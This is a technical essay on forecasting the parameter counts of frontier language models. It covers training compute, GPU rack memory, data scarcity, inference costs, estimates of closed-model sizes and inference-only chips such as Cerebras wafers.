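Some of the inputs are optimistic. NVFP4's scaling factors take up extra space and lower every ceiling by about a ninth. Three tokens per pass is also more than the 1.8 that DeepSeek got from multi-token prediction. At 1.8, the longest chain of Rubin racks shrinks from four to two, and the ceiling is 41 trillion parameters. A GB200 rack with full memory would miss the target of 80 tokens per second. However, a provider willing to sell a slower model could use a longer chain.

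### From training compute to parameters

A ceiling on size matters only if developers have enough compute to train a model that large. Nesov assumes that a developer trains for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. For models released in 2026, he assumes 200,000 H100s, which gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

For later years, he estimates training compute from power capacity. He expects a leading AI company to have 10 gigawatts of its own computing capacity at the end of 2027 and 40 at the end of 2030, and to use between a quarter and a third of it for one training run. On these assumptions, the 2031 model is trained with 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. His estimates are cautious compared with the recent trend and Epoch AI's forecast, since compute grows 2.8-fold a year rather than the recent 5-fold and reaches the level Epoch AI forecasts for 2030 about a year late.

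The number of active parameters follows from the 6N rule. If a compute-optimal model trains on r tokens per active parameter, then

training compute = 6 × active parameters × (r × active parameters)

active parameters = √(training compute / 6r)

Nesov takes r from published experiments. Meta's tests for Llama 3 suggest about 40 tokens per parameter for a large dense model. Other experiments suggest that the best ratio is three times as high for a mixture-of-experts model with a sparsity ratio of 8, and six times as high at a ratio of 30, which gives 120 and 240 tokens. For 2026 he uses 120:

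√(1.3 × 10^27 / 720) ≈ 1.3 trillion active parameters

With a sparsity ratio of 8, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total and needs about 160 trillion training tokens.

From 2027 the optimal number of tokens exceeds the 200 trillion that Nesov thinks developers can find, and he divides the shortfall equally between repeating the data and enlarging the model. In 2028, for example, with 2 × 10^28 FLOP and a sparsity ratio of 30, the optimum is 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens, which is 4.5 times the available text. The developer therefore multiplies the active parameters by √4.5, or about 2.1, and trains on the data 2.1 times. The resulting model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion in total.

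### The forecast year by year

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Sparsity ratio | Active parameters (trillion) | Total parameters (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 | 0.53 | 4.2, too big to serve |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 3.8 | 30 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 7.9 | 240 |
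| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 30 | 22 | 650 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 30 | 26 | 790 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30 | 48 | 1,400 |

In 2023 and 2024, the memory of eight-GPU servers limited the size of models. The compute-optimal model of 2024 would have had 4.2 trillion parameters, but these servers could run models with only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at the target speed. Developers had to train smaller models or sell slow, expensive ones.

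The 72-GPU racks that followed can hold compute-optimal models with a sparsity ratio of 8, but not much sparser ones. A 2027 model with a ratio of 30 would have 96 trillion parameters, more than the 83 trillion that rack memory allows that year. Rack memory therefore limits sparsity in 2026 and 2027, while training compute limits the number of active parameters.

From 2028, Kyber racks would have room even for the sparser models, so training compute would be the only limit on model size. The 2031 model would have 1.4 quadrillion parameters and still fit on year-old hardware. The shortage of data makes the model about four times as large as it would be with unlimited text.

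Growth in training compute explains little of the 24-fold increase in model size between 2026 and 2028. Compute grows 15-fold, which by itself would raise the number of active parameters less than 4-fold. The higher token ratio of sparse models reduces that factor to 2.8, and the data shortage raises it again to about 6. The change in sparsity ratio from 8 to 30 accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 4. Nesov expects a much smaller gain in ability than the increase in size suggests. He estimates that the 2028 model would perform as if it had 20 times the training compute of the 2026 model, whereas a dense model 24 times as large would normally take almost 600 times the compute.

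The cost of using such a model also grows much less than its size. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, is about as large as his 2026 model. The cost of input tokens depends mainly on the number of active parameters. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters, but he expects arithmetic on Rubin chips to cost 1.8 times less than on the GB200. The 2028 model would therefore cost about $33 per million input tokens, with 24 times as many total parameters.

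### Undisclosed sizes

Nobody outside the leading companies can check the early part of this forecast, because those companies do not publish their model sizes. Nesov relies on rumours and on how much compute a developer probably had.

Rumoured model sizes match his estimates only loosely. One rumour puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, above his ceiling of 1.3 trillion for 2023. He attributes this to models not yet writing out long chains of reasoning, so slow generation mattered less. He thinks GPT-4.5 was close to his 2025 size of 7.2 trillion parameters. OpenAI released it before GB200 racks were available in quantity, and it would have needed a chain of five servers with eight B200s each. Each pass would have taken 68 milliseconds, limiting generation to 44 tokens per second even with three tokens per pass.

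Nesov's estimates fit what happened to GPT-4.5, which was expensive and which OpenAI withdrew within months. But he already knew this when he made them, so the fit is only weak evidence that they are right. OpenAI also did not bring the model back as a reasoning model once it had racks that could serve it cheaply. This is a problem for the forecast, and Nesov says he does not know why it happened.

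Published model sizes are much smaller, with the largest Chinese models having between 1 and 2 trillion parameters. Nesov replies that their developers have less training compute and design for eight-GPU servers, which hold about a trillion parameters. Because the server fixes total size and there is little compute for active parameters, high sparsity is the natural choice. This explanation is plausible, but it means the published models cannot be used to test his figures for American companies.

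### Scarce training data

The forecast is more sensitive to the supply of text. Combining Nesov's formula for active parameters with his rule for the shortfall gives, for a model that has run out of new data,

active parameters = (training compute / 6)^(3/4) / (r^(1/4) × unique tokens^(1/2))

With unlimited data, doubling the training compute would raise the number of active parameters by 41%. Under this formula, it raises the number by 68%, because data is scarce and the developer has no new text to use the extra compute on.

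Doubling the supply of unique tokens lowers the number of active parameters by 29%. Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of data will be available by 2030. With 400 trillion tokens, Nesov's 2031 model would have 1 quadrillion parameters instead of 1.4 quadrillion. With more than 3 quadrillion tokens, there would be no data shortage, and the model would have about 370 trillion parameters.

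Nesov's rule for dividing the shortfall rests on thin evidence. He says a paper from May 2026 can be read as vaguely suggesting it, and he considers it plausible for up to four or five passes through the data, which covers the 2031 model's 3.9 passes. The data shortage also weakens the case for a sparsity ratio of 30, as Nesov accepts, because sparser models need more tokens to reach their potential. If developers kept a ratio of 8 in 2031, the model would have slightly more active parameters (57 trillion instead of 48 trillion) but only about 450 trillion in total.

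Critics have also questioned the fixed number of tokens per parameter. A newer scaling law called Farseer implies that the best ratio rises with training compute. Nesov replies that he takes the ratio directly from experiments and expects it to stay roughly stable. He also points out that Farseer is extrapolated from runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a 70-millionth of the compute in his 2031 run. The disagreement has only a modest effect on model size, because the ratio enters the formula as a fourth root. If the true ratio were twice as high, the model would have 16% fewer active parameters.

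### Serving a model across many servers

Nesov's ceilings assume that all the experts in a layer sit within one scale-up domain. The 320-GPU setup for DeepSeek-V3 seems to contradict this assumption. With 80 GB per GPU, it has 25.6 TB of memory, 40 times as much as one server. If a developer can spread a model across 40 servers efficiently, rack size does not limit model size.

Nesov accepts that wide expert parallelism works for DeepSeek-V3 but doubts that it works for much larger models. Tokens cross the slower network twice in every layer, and each crossing adds delay. DeepSeek also restricted its router to experts on four servers, and he thinks such restrictions would not work for the largest models.

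DeepSeek's own figures partly support Nesov's view. Its network limits each user to about 54 tokens per second in practice, or 97 with multi-token prediction, just above his target. A model with vectors twice as long and one and a half times as many layers would send three times as much data per token for the same number of experts, which would lower the limit from 97 to about 32 tokens per second. Faster networks or smaller batches would raise it. His point about the router is weaker, because DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 are larger and sparser than DeepSeek-V3 and have dropped the limit on servers.

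He also argues that developers would gain little by exceeding the ceilings. The models he projects from 2028 onward are already very sparse, so adding more inactive parameters would improve them only slightly. He says the largest models will probably reach the sizes he gives, because most of the cost lies in active parameters and caches, but that some may exceed them. On this reading, DeepSeek's method matters most for 2026 and 2027, when the racks are too small for a sparsity ratio of 30.

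### NVIDIA's roadmap and the Kyber report

The figures for 2028 and later depend on racks that NVIDIA has not yet delivered. The 72-GPU rack, which NVIDIA calls Oberon, is the safest part of the plan. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that the Rubin version was ramping up to full production. Kerravala (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought this version into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

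NVIDIA showed an updated Kyber rack at its conference in March 2026. Lockwood describes it as having 36 sleds with four GPU sockets each, or 144 in all. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company also presented two systems that join several racks with optical links. The NVL576 connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs in one domain, and the NVL1152 connects 1,152 Feynman GPUs. Nesov's Feynman figures assume the NVL1152, which is equivalent to eight Kyber racks.

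In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber AI rack had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to the midplane, the circuit board that connects the GPU trays to the switches. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, the manufacturer makes this 78-layer board by pressing three 26-layer boards together. Using copper cables instead would take more than 20,000 per rack.

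NVIDIA had planned a fallback that placed two 72-GPU racks back to back. Cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of operating it, and NVIDIA dropped the idea. SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576 to be late as well, or to ship only in small numbers. It also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the Rubin Ultra chip with four compute dies and kept a version with two, which has about half the performance.

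NVIDIA denied that its Kyber rack was late, according to Tu (2026) in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. The company said its roadmap was intact, but James (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that it did not specify which one. A week later, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber report, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

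Kerravala reports that in November NVIDIA still planned Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. But the Rubin Ultra chips could arrive on time even if the new Kyber rack does not, because they also fit in Oberon racks. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to sell many more Oberon racks to make up for the missing Kyber systems.

If SemiAnalysis is right, Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 no longer fits in memory. A two-die Rubin Ultra with eight 48 GB memory stacks has 384 GB, so a 72-GPU rack has about 28 TB, and a chain of four racks can serve a model with 110 trillion parameters. The developer would have to lower the sparsity ratio from 30 to about 13. Nesov estimates that even lowering it from 30 to 8 would hurt performance only as much as halving the training compute. The model would therefore be less than half the size but not dramatically worse.

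Even if Kyber arrives on time, the smaller chip would lower the ceiling for 2028. With 144 two-die chips, a Kyber rack would hold 55 TB, half of what Nesov assumed, and the ceiling would be about 220 trillion. Wccftech reported that NVIDIA would keep the performance it had announced by combining the smaller chips on the circuit board, but the rack Lockwood describes has only 144 sockets, too few to replace every four-die chip with two smaller ones.

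A one-year delay would not affect the 2031 figure, because the first Feynman systems would still be in place by then. If the optical links failed, the figure would fall, because the largest domain would be a single Kyber rack. On Nesov's assumptions, a chain of four such racks with second-year Feynman chips could serve about 370 trillion parameters instead of 2.9 quadrillion.

All these ceilings apply to NVIDIA's systems. Google's TPUs already work in much larger domains, and SemiAnalysis thinks the delay gives Google and AMD a chance to overtake NVIDIA in this respect. A developer that uses TPUs could serve a very large model in 2028 whatever happens to Kyber.

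### Which results change most

The figures below come from applying Nesov's formulas with one assumption changed at a time:

| Assumption | Total parameters in 2028 (trillion) | Total parameters in 2031 (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's forecast | 240 | 1,400 |
| Half the training compute | 140 | 850 |
| 400 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 | 170 | 1,000 |
| No shortage of data | 110 | 370 |
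| Sparsity ratio stays at 8 | 75 | 450 |
| Kyber a year late, two-die Rubin Ultra | 110 | 1,400 |
| Optical links between racks fail | 240 | 370 |

Total size is the least reliable part of the forecast because it depends directly on the sparsity ratio. The number of active parameters changes much less when the racks or the sparsity ratio change. For 2028, it is between about 8 and 9.5 trillion in both the Kyber case and the case with a sparsity ratio of 8. It falls to 3.7 trillion only if developers have plenty of data.

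Even the lowest figure for 2028 is more than seven times Nesov's estimate for 2026, so the upward trend would hold without Kyber or any other single assumption in the table. But it depends on developers devoting at least a quarter of their compute to one training run and choosing the compute-optimal model size for it. Developers also need that compute for experiments, and they can deliberately train a smaller model on more text to make it cheaper to use.

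## What pushes model sizes down, and how sizes have moved

A compute-optimal model has the lowest error for its training compute, but its developer also has to pay to run it. The arithmetic needed to process each token is proportional to the model's number of active parameters, so a developer who expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. The largest published models now have three times as many total parameters as in 2022, but less than a tenth as many active ones.

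### Training past the compute-optimal point

The usual compute-optimal rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter comes from a 2022 DeepMind study. DeepMind used the rule to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the much larger GPT-3. The rule counts only the cost of training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of use. For a model with N parameters:

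total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens served

The tokens served include both users' input and the model's output. To compare models of equal quality, Sardana and colleagues use DeepMind's formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.336 + 411 / (training tokens)^0.283

A developer can therefore make up for fewer parameters by training on more text, but each further cut in parameters requires a larger increase in text. For a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters, and whose users will need 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime, Sardana and colleagues recommend a model with 7 billion parameters. The last column applies the same formulas to a model half that size.

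| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion | 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillion) | 0.58 | 1.24 | 5.3 |
| Training compute (10^22 FLOP) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Serving compute (10^22 FLOP) | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Total (10^22 FLOP) | 9.7 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model takes 16% more compute to train but 17% less overall. The smallest model needs so much extra text that it takes more compute than the original. The formula implies that no amount of text would be enough for a model with fewer than about 1.3 billion parameters.

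Training a smaller model on more text saves more compute as demand grows. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which needs 28% less compute. If users need far fewer tokens than the model trains on, the best size is close to the compute-optimal one.

Minimising dollars instead of FLOP can favour even smaller models, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training models. Sardana and colleagues assume that training reaches 50% of peak speed and generation only 1%. For a model at the 30-billion-parameter quality level that serves 5 trillion tokens, FLOP is lowest at 16.4 billion parameters, while cost is lowest at 8.6 billion.

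But 1% is typical of very small batches. At 20%, which the example in the previous section reached with 100 users, the same cost formula gives about 17.5 billion parameters. A provider with many customers therefore has much less reason to shrink its models than one with few.

Sardana and colleagues also checked whether small models keep learning from so much text. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly at high ratios than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the model sizes it gives are probably somewhat too small. They trained no model above 2.5 billion parameters on more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the evidence for larger models is limited.

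Developers have trained models on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, and a year later trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter.

Sardana and colleagues assume that text is unlimited. This is reasonable for an 8-billion-parameter model, but much less so for the largest models, where a shortage of text favours more parameters.

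In a mixture-of-experts model, N in the cost formula is the number of active parameters, so heavy demand pushes down the active parameter count much more than the total.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes many tokens that the user never sees. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of ten reasoning tokens for every visible one. If the 2 trillion served tokens in the table were all visible output, the model would have to generate 22 trillion in total. The best size under the formula would then fall from 7 billion parameters to about 3.8 billion. Users also wait for the reasoning to finish, which makes a faster model more valuable.

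Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and learning from it takes 6N, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. But if chips do a fifth as many FLOP per second during generation as during learning, generation takes more chip time. Attempts the developer discards add generation time but no learning time.

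All of these costs rise with N, but the smallest model is not necessarily best, because a larger one may solve a problem in fewer attempts or with less reasoning. Erdil expects larger models to gain more from a growing inference budget, because small ones can lose coherence over long texts or miss complicated patterns. But in 2024 he estimated that running a model with 100 trillion parameters on existing hardware, at 10 to 20 tokens per second, would cost about $3,000 per million tokens. That price would approach the cost of hiring a person, so he guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that did more reasoning would win most customers.

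### How many tokens the world can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's Blackwell GPUs could generate. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold 3.4 million of them in its GB200 and GB300 systems, and they accounted for about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, and give each user at least 35 tokens per second.

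Epoch AI adjusted a roofline calculation to match 111 measured runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The 30% also reflects delays in communication between GPUs.

| Input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
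| 128,000 | 0.5 billion |

Serving coding agents that read 128,000 tokens before writing 1,000 would cut the world's token output to a fortieth of what it would be with short requests.

For comparison, all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, and most of those were probably input. The chips could therefore meet existing demand with a trillion-parameter model if inputs were short or of medium length. But if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second. With long inputs, the Blackwell chips would have difficulty supplying that.

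Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI expects the number of tokens that chips can produce with a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that providers process has grown about tenfold a year. These rates are not directly comparable, because nobody outside the providers knows how large their models are. If providers moved users to smaller models, demand for tokens from a model of fixed size grew less than tenfold a year.

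If the gap is real, the price of tokens from large models should rise. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, leaving the largest ones for work that justifies a high price, such as programming. Anthropic has already reduced its customers' quotas at busy times.

### Why small models keep improving

Newer models can be smaller than older ones without performing worse. Scientific American cites results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do it.

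One cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the large model writes the training text. The small model can also learn from the probabilities that the large model assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably used distillation to make GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Distillation makes small models better, but someone must still train the large model first.

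Epoch AI lists scores for small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% in September 2024. Four months later, a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1 model scored 62% with the same number of parameters, although it uses more tokens per question because it writes out its reasoning. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 30% for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 61% for another DeepSeek distillation in May 2025.

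Better hardware also makes a given level of ability cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Price of Progress*. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, counting only models that beat earlier ones on price or score.

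To remove the effect of changing profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to serve these models, so prices should be close to costs. Finally, they divided out the improvement in hardware, which they estimated lowers costs by 30% per year.

| Annual fall in the price of a given score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
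|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The remaining factor of about 3 includes distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient software. The factor is 3.1 with Epoch AI's newer estimate that hardware speed per dollar grows 49% a year, so it depends little on the choice of hardware trend. The statistical uncertainty is larger, with 90% intervals from roughly 1.5 to 7 or 8.

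The factor describes the most cost-effective models, not typical ones. Among all the open-weight models in the data, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the uncertainty interval includes no decline.

A threefold annual gain would roughly close the gap between tenfold growth in demand and 3.4-fold growth in supply. But people also find new uses for tokens as they get cheaper, so providers may still be unable to meet demand.

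The cheapest models and the best ones have moved in opposite directions. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models became larger and reasoned for longer. Dense open models gave the best value at the lowest scores, while mixture-of-experts models did so at higher ones. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, though, so their design may not fully explain their better value.

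### Phones and laptops

A phone or laptop serves one user, so it gains nothing from batching across users. It has to read all the active parameters from memory for every token:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active parameters

The speed of the device's memory therefore limits active parameters, and its size limits total ones.

Most of the progress on these devices has come from better models. Willison's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* describes a laptop with 64 GB of memory that could barely run a GPT-3-level model in March 2023. By the end of 2024, the same laptop ran several models comparable to GPT-4, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

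In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming GPU costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

The real delay is probably longer, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models of all sizes with the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. A model that fits on a gaming GPU would be further behind.

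Developers have also fit larger models into the same memory. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B for the iPhone 17 Pro. The original takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. PrismML restricts nearly every weight to −1 or +1 and adds a scaling factor for each group of weights, which comes to 1.125 bits per weight and 3.9 GB. A phone that could read 60 billion bytes per second would generate at most about 15 tokens per second with this model. Weights can hardly use fewer bits than this, so larger models on phones will need more memory.

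In November 2026 the company Edge0 (2026) released a 145-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop at over 80 tokens per second with 29 GB of memory. If all the parameters are in memory, each takes at most 1.6 bits. Reading all 29 GB for every token at that speed would require 2.3 TB per second, about 70% of an H100's bandwidth, so the model must use only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Edge0 reports that the model is competitive with certain frontier models on coding and reasoning.

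### Published model sizes

Until 2022 the leading developers usually published the sizes of their models, and those sizes grew very quickly. OpenAI's models went from 117 million parameters to 175 billion in two years. These were dense models, so total and active parameters were the same. This table shows large models whose developers disclosed both numbers:

| Year | Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) |
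|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 175 |
| 2022 | Google's PaLM | 540 | 540 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 |

Total parameters have kept rising, apart from a dip in 2024. Active parameters fell sharply when developers switched from dense to mixture-of-experts models, and have risen only slightly since. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses less than a third as much arithmetic to generate a token, not counting attention.

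The early growth in model size was partly a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used their scaling law to recommend spending extra compute mostly on larger models, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. In 2022, DeepMind recommended about ten times as many tokens per parameter. Erdil points out that this correction made models smaller but can't do so again.

The table is a poor guide to the largest models in use, because its latest entries all come from Chinese companies and the leading American developers no longer disclose sizes.

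### Estimates for closed models

Around 280 billion of GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters are active, according to the anonymous blog Dataku. Erdil calculated that the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if the earlier trend had continued. He concluded that they had become much smaller instead.

Erdil's evidence was price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, which generated at most about 55 tokens per second. GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150. Erdil used a model of inference costs on H200 GPUs, at $3 an hour each, to work out how small GPT-4o had to be to run that fast at a profit. He arrived at about 200 billion total parameters, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and cost $15, so he guessed 400 billion.

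A 2026 paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated size from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can reason its way to some answers, but it has to store an arbitrary fact in its parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* lists the paper's results, which appear here with the other estimates of total parameters:

| Model | Released | Total parameters (trillion) | Basis |
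|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 | Rumour |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.2 | Price and speed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.72 | Obscure facts |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.4 | Price and speed |
| o1 | 2024 | 3.5 | Obscure facts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 5.3 | Obscure facts |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 9.7 | Obscure facts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 10 | Rumour |

The two methods' estimates for GPT-4o differ by a factor of 3.6, though both are below the size of GPT-4. The estimates based on obscure facts are especially doubtful for reasoning models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), OpenAI built its models from o1 to GPT-5.5 on foundations from the GPT-4o era. If o1 has as many parameters as GPT-4o, the method should estimate the same size for both, but its estimate for o1 is almost five times as high. Different scoring choices lower the estimate for GPT-5.5 to as little as 2.6 trillion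 parameters, and the paper's author has since conceded that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

Prices give a rougher but independent indication of model size. GPT-5.5's price per output token is 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. From this, Epoch AI infers that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters. Price comparisons cannot separate total from active parameters, since both raise the cost.

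Leakers quoted by 凤凰网, not OpenAI, gave the figure of 10 trillion parameters for GPT-6 Astra. The figure is compatible with the model's training compute. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest for any model and nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. Under Nesov's assumptions, a compute-optimal model trained with that much compute would have about 1.1 trillion active and 9 trillion total parameters at a sparsity ratio of 8, or 0.8 trillion active and 24 trillion total at a ratio of 30. If OpenAI trained past the compute-optimal point to save on inference, both parameter counts would be lower.

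If the rumour is right, OpenAI reached 10 trillion parameters almost two years later than the trend before GPT-4 implied. In 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, but developers have not published the sizes needed to check this. He also thought it somewhat more likely than not that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that generation appeared. A 10-trillion-parameter Astra would be less than six times the size of GPT-4, which is consistent with that forecast so far.

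## Chips designed only for inference

Chip makers have usually made inference accelerators by scaling down training systems, using fewer chips or putting less memory on each. Several companies now make or plan hardware specifically for inference, and much of it targets decode. Some of these designs suit small models and others very large ones, mainly because they differ in how much memory they have and how fast they can read it.

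### Memory for decode

Because small-batch decode is memory-bound, Ma and Patterson recommend improving memory and the links between chips instead of adding arithmetic units. During decode, chips exchange small, frequent messages, so the delay in starting each transfer matters more than link bandwidth.

Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so a chip designed only for inference can keep them in memory that wears out with repeated writing, or even build them into its circuits. Training adjusts the weights at every step, which rules out both options.

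The time to read a whole memory limits how quickly a dense model that fills it can generate text:

| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory of one Cerebras wafer | 44 | 21,000,000 | 0.002 milliseconds |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 29 milliseconds |
| One high-bandwidth flash stack | 512 | 1,638 | 313 milliseconds |
| One DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 1,250 milliseconds |

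The wafer's figures come from *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), and the others are Ma and Patterson's rough estimates. The table compares speeds without adjusting for price, and a wafer costs far more than a stack of memory.

### Keeping the whole model on the chip

SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Cerebras fits a lot of it on one processor by making the processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. SRAM takes up half the processor's area. Groq's chips also store the model in SRAM, but each chip is an ordinary size and holds only 0.5 GB.

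The Cerebras wafer performs 15.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Cerebras advertises eight times as much by assuming that most of the numbers are zeros. Dividing the first figure by the bandwidth gives a balance point of 0.74 FLOP per byte. Decode for a single user performs about 1 FLOP per byte with 16-bit weights, so one user of a dense model is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Batching therefore saves a provider much less on wafers than on GPUs.

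The wafer's weakness is capacity. The minimum number of wafers for a model is the size of its weights divided by 44 GB. For one trillion parameters:

| Bits per weight | Weights (GB) | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 46 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 23 |
| 4 | 500 | 12 |

At 4 bits, the same model would need 1,000 Groq chips.

KV caches take up additional memory. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to offer its full context of a million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. Forty wafers cost over $20 million. A buyer could get five GB300 racks, with 100 TB of HBM in total, for the price of 24 wafer systems, with about 1 TB of SRAM in total.

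Buyers get faster output. Cerebras (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. Some customers will pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras.

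At 981 tokens per second, Kimi K2.6 takes about 1,020 microseconds per token on Cerebras's wafers, and memory bandwidth explains very little of that time. Cerebras stores the weights at 4 bits, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. Reading every byte on 12 wafers takes 25 microseconds, and the arithmetic for one token would take about 4 microseconds at peak speed. Most of the time per token is probably delay as data moves between cores, layers and wafers, which supports Ma and Patterson's emphasis on delays.

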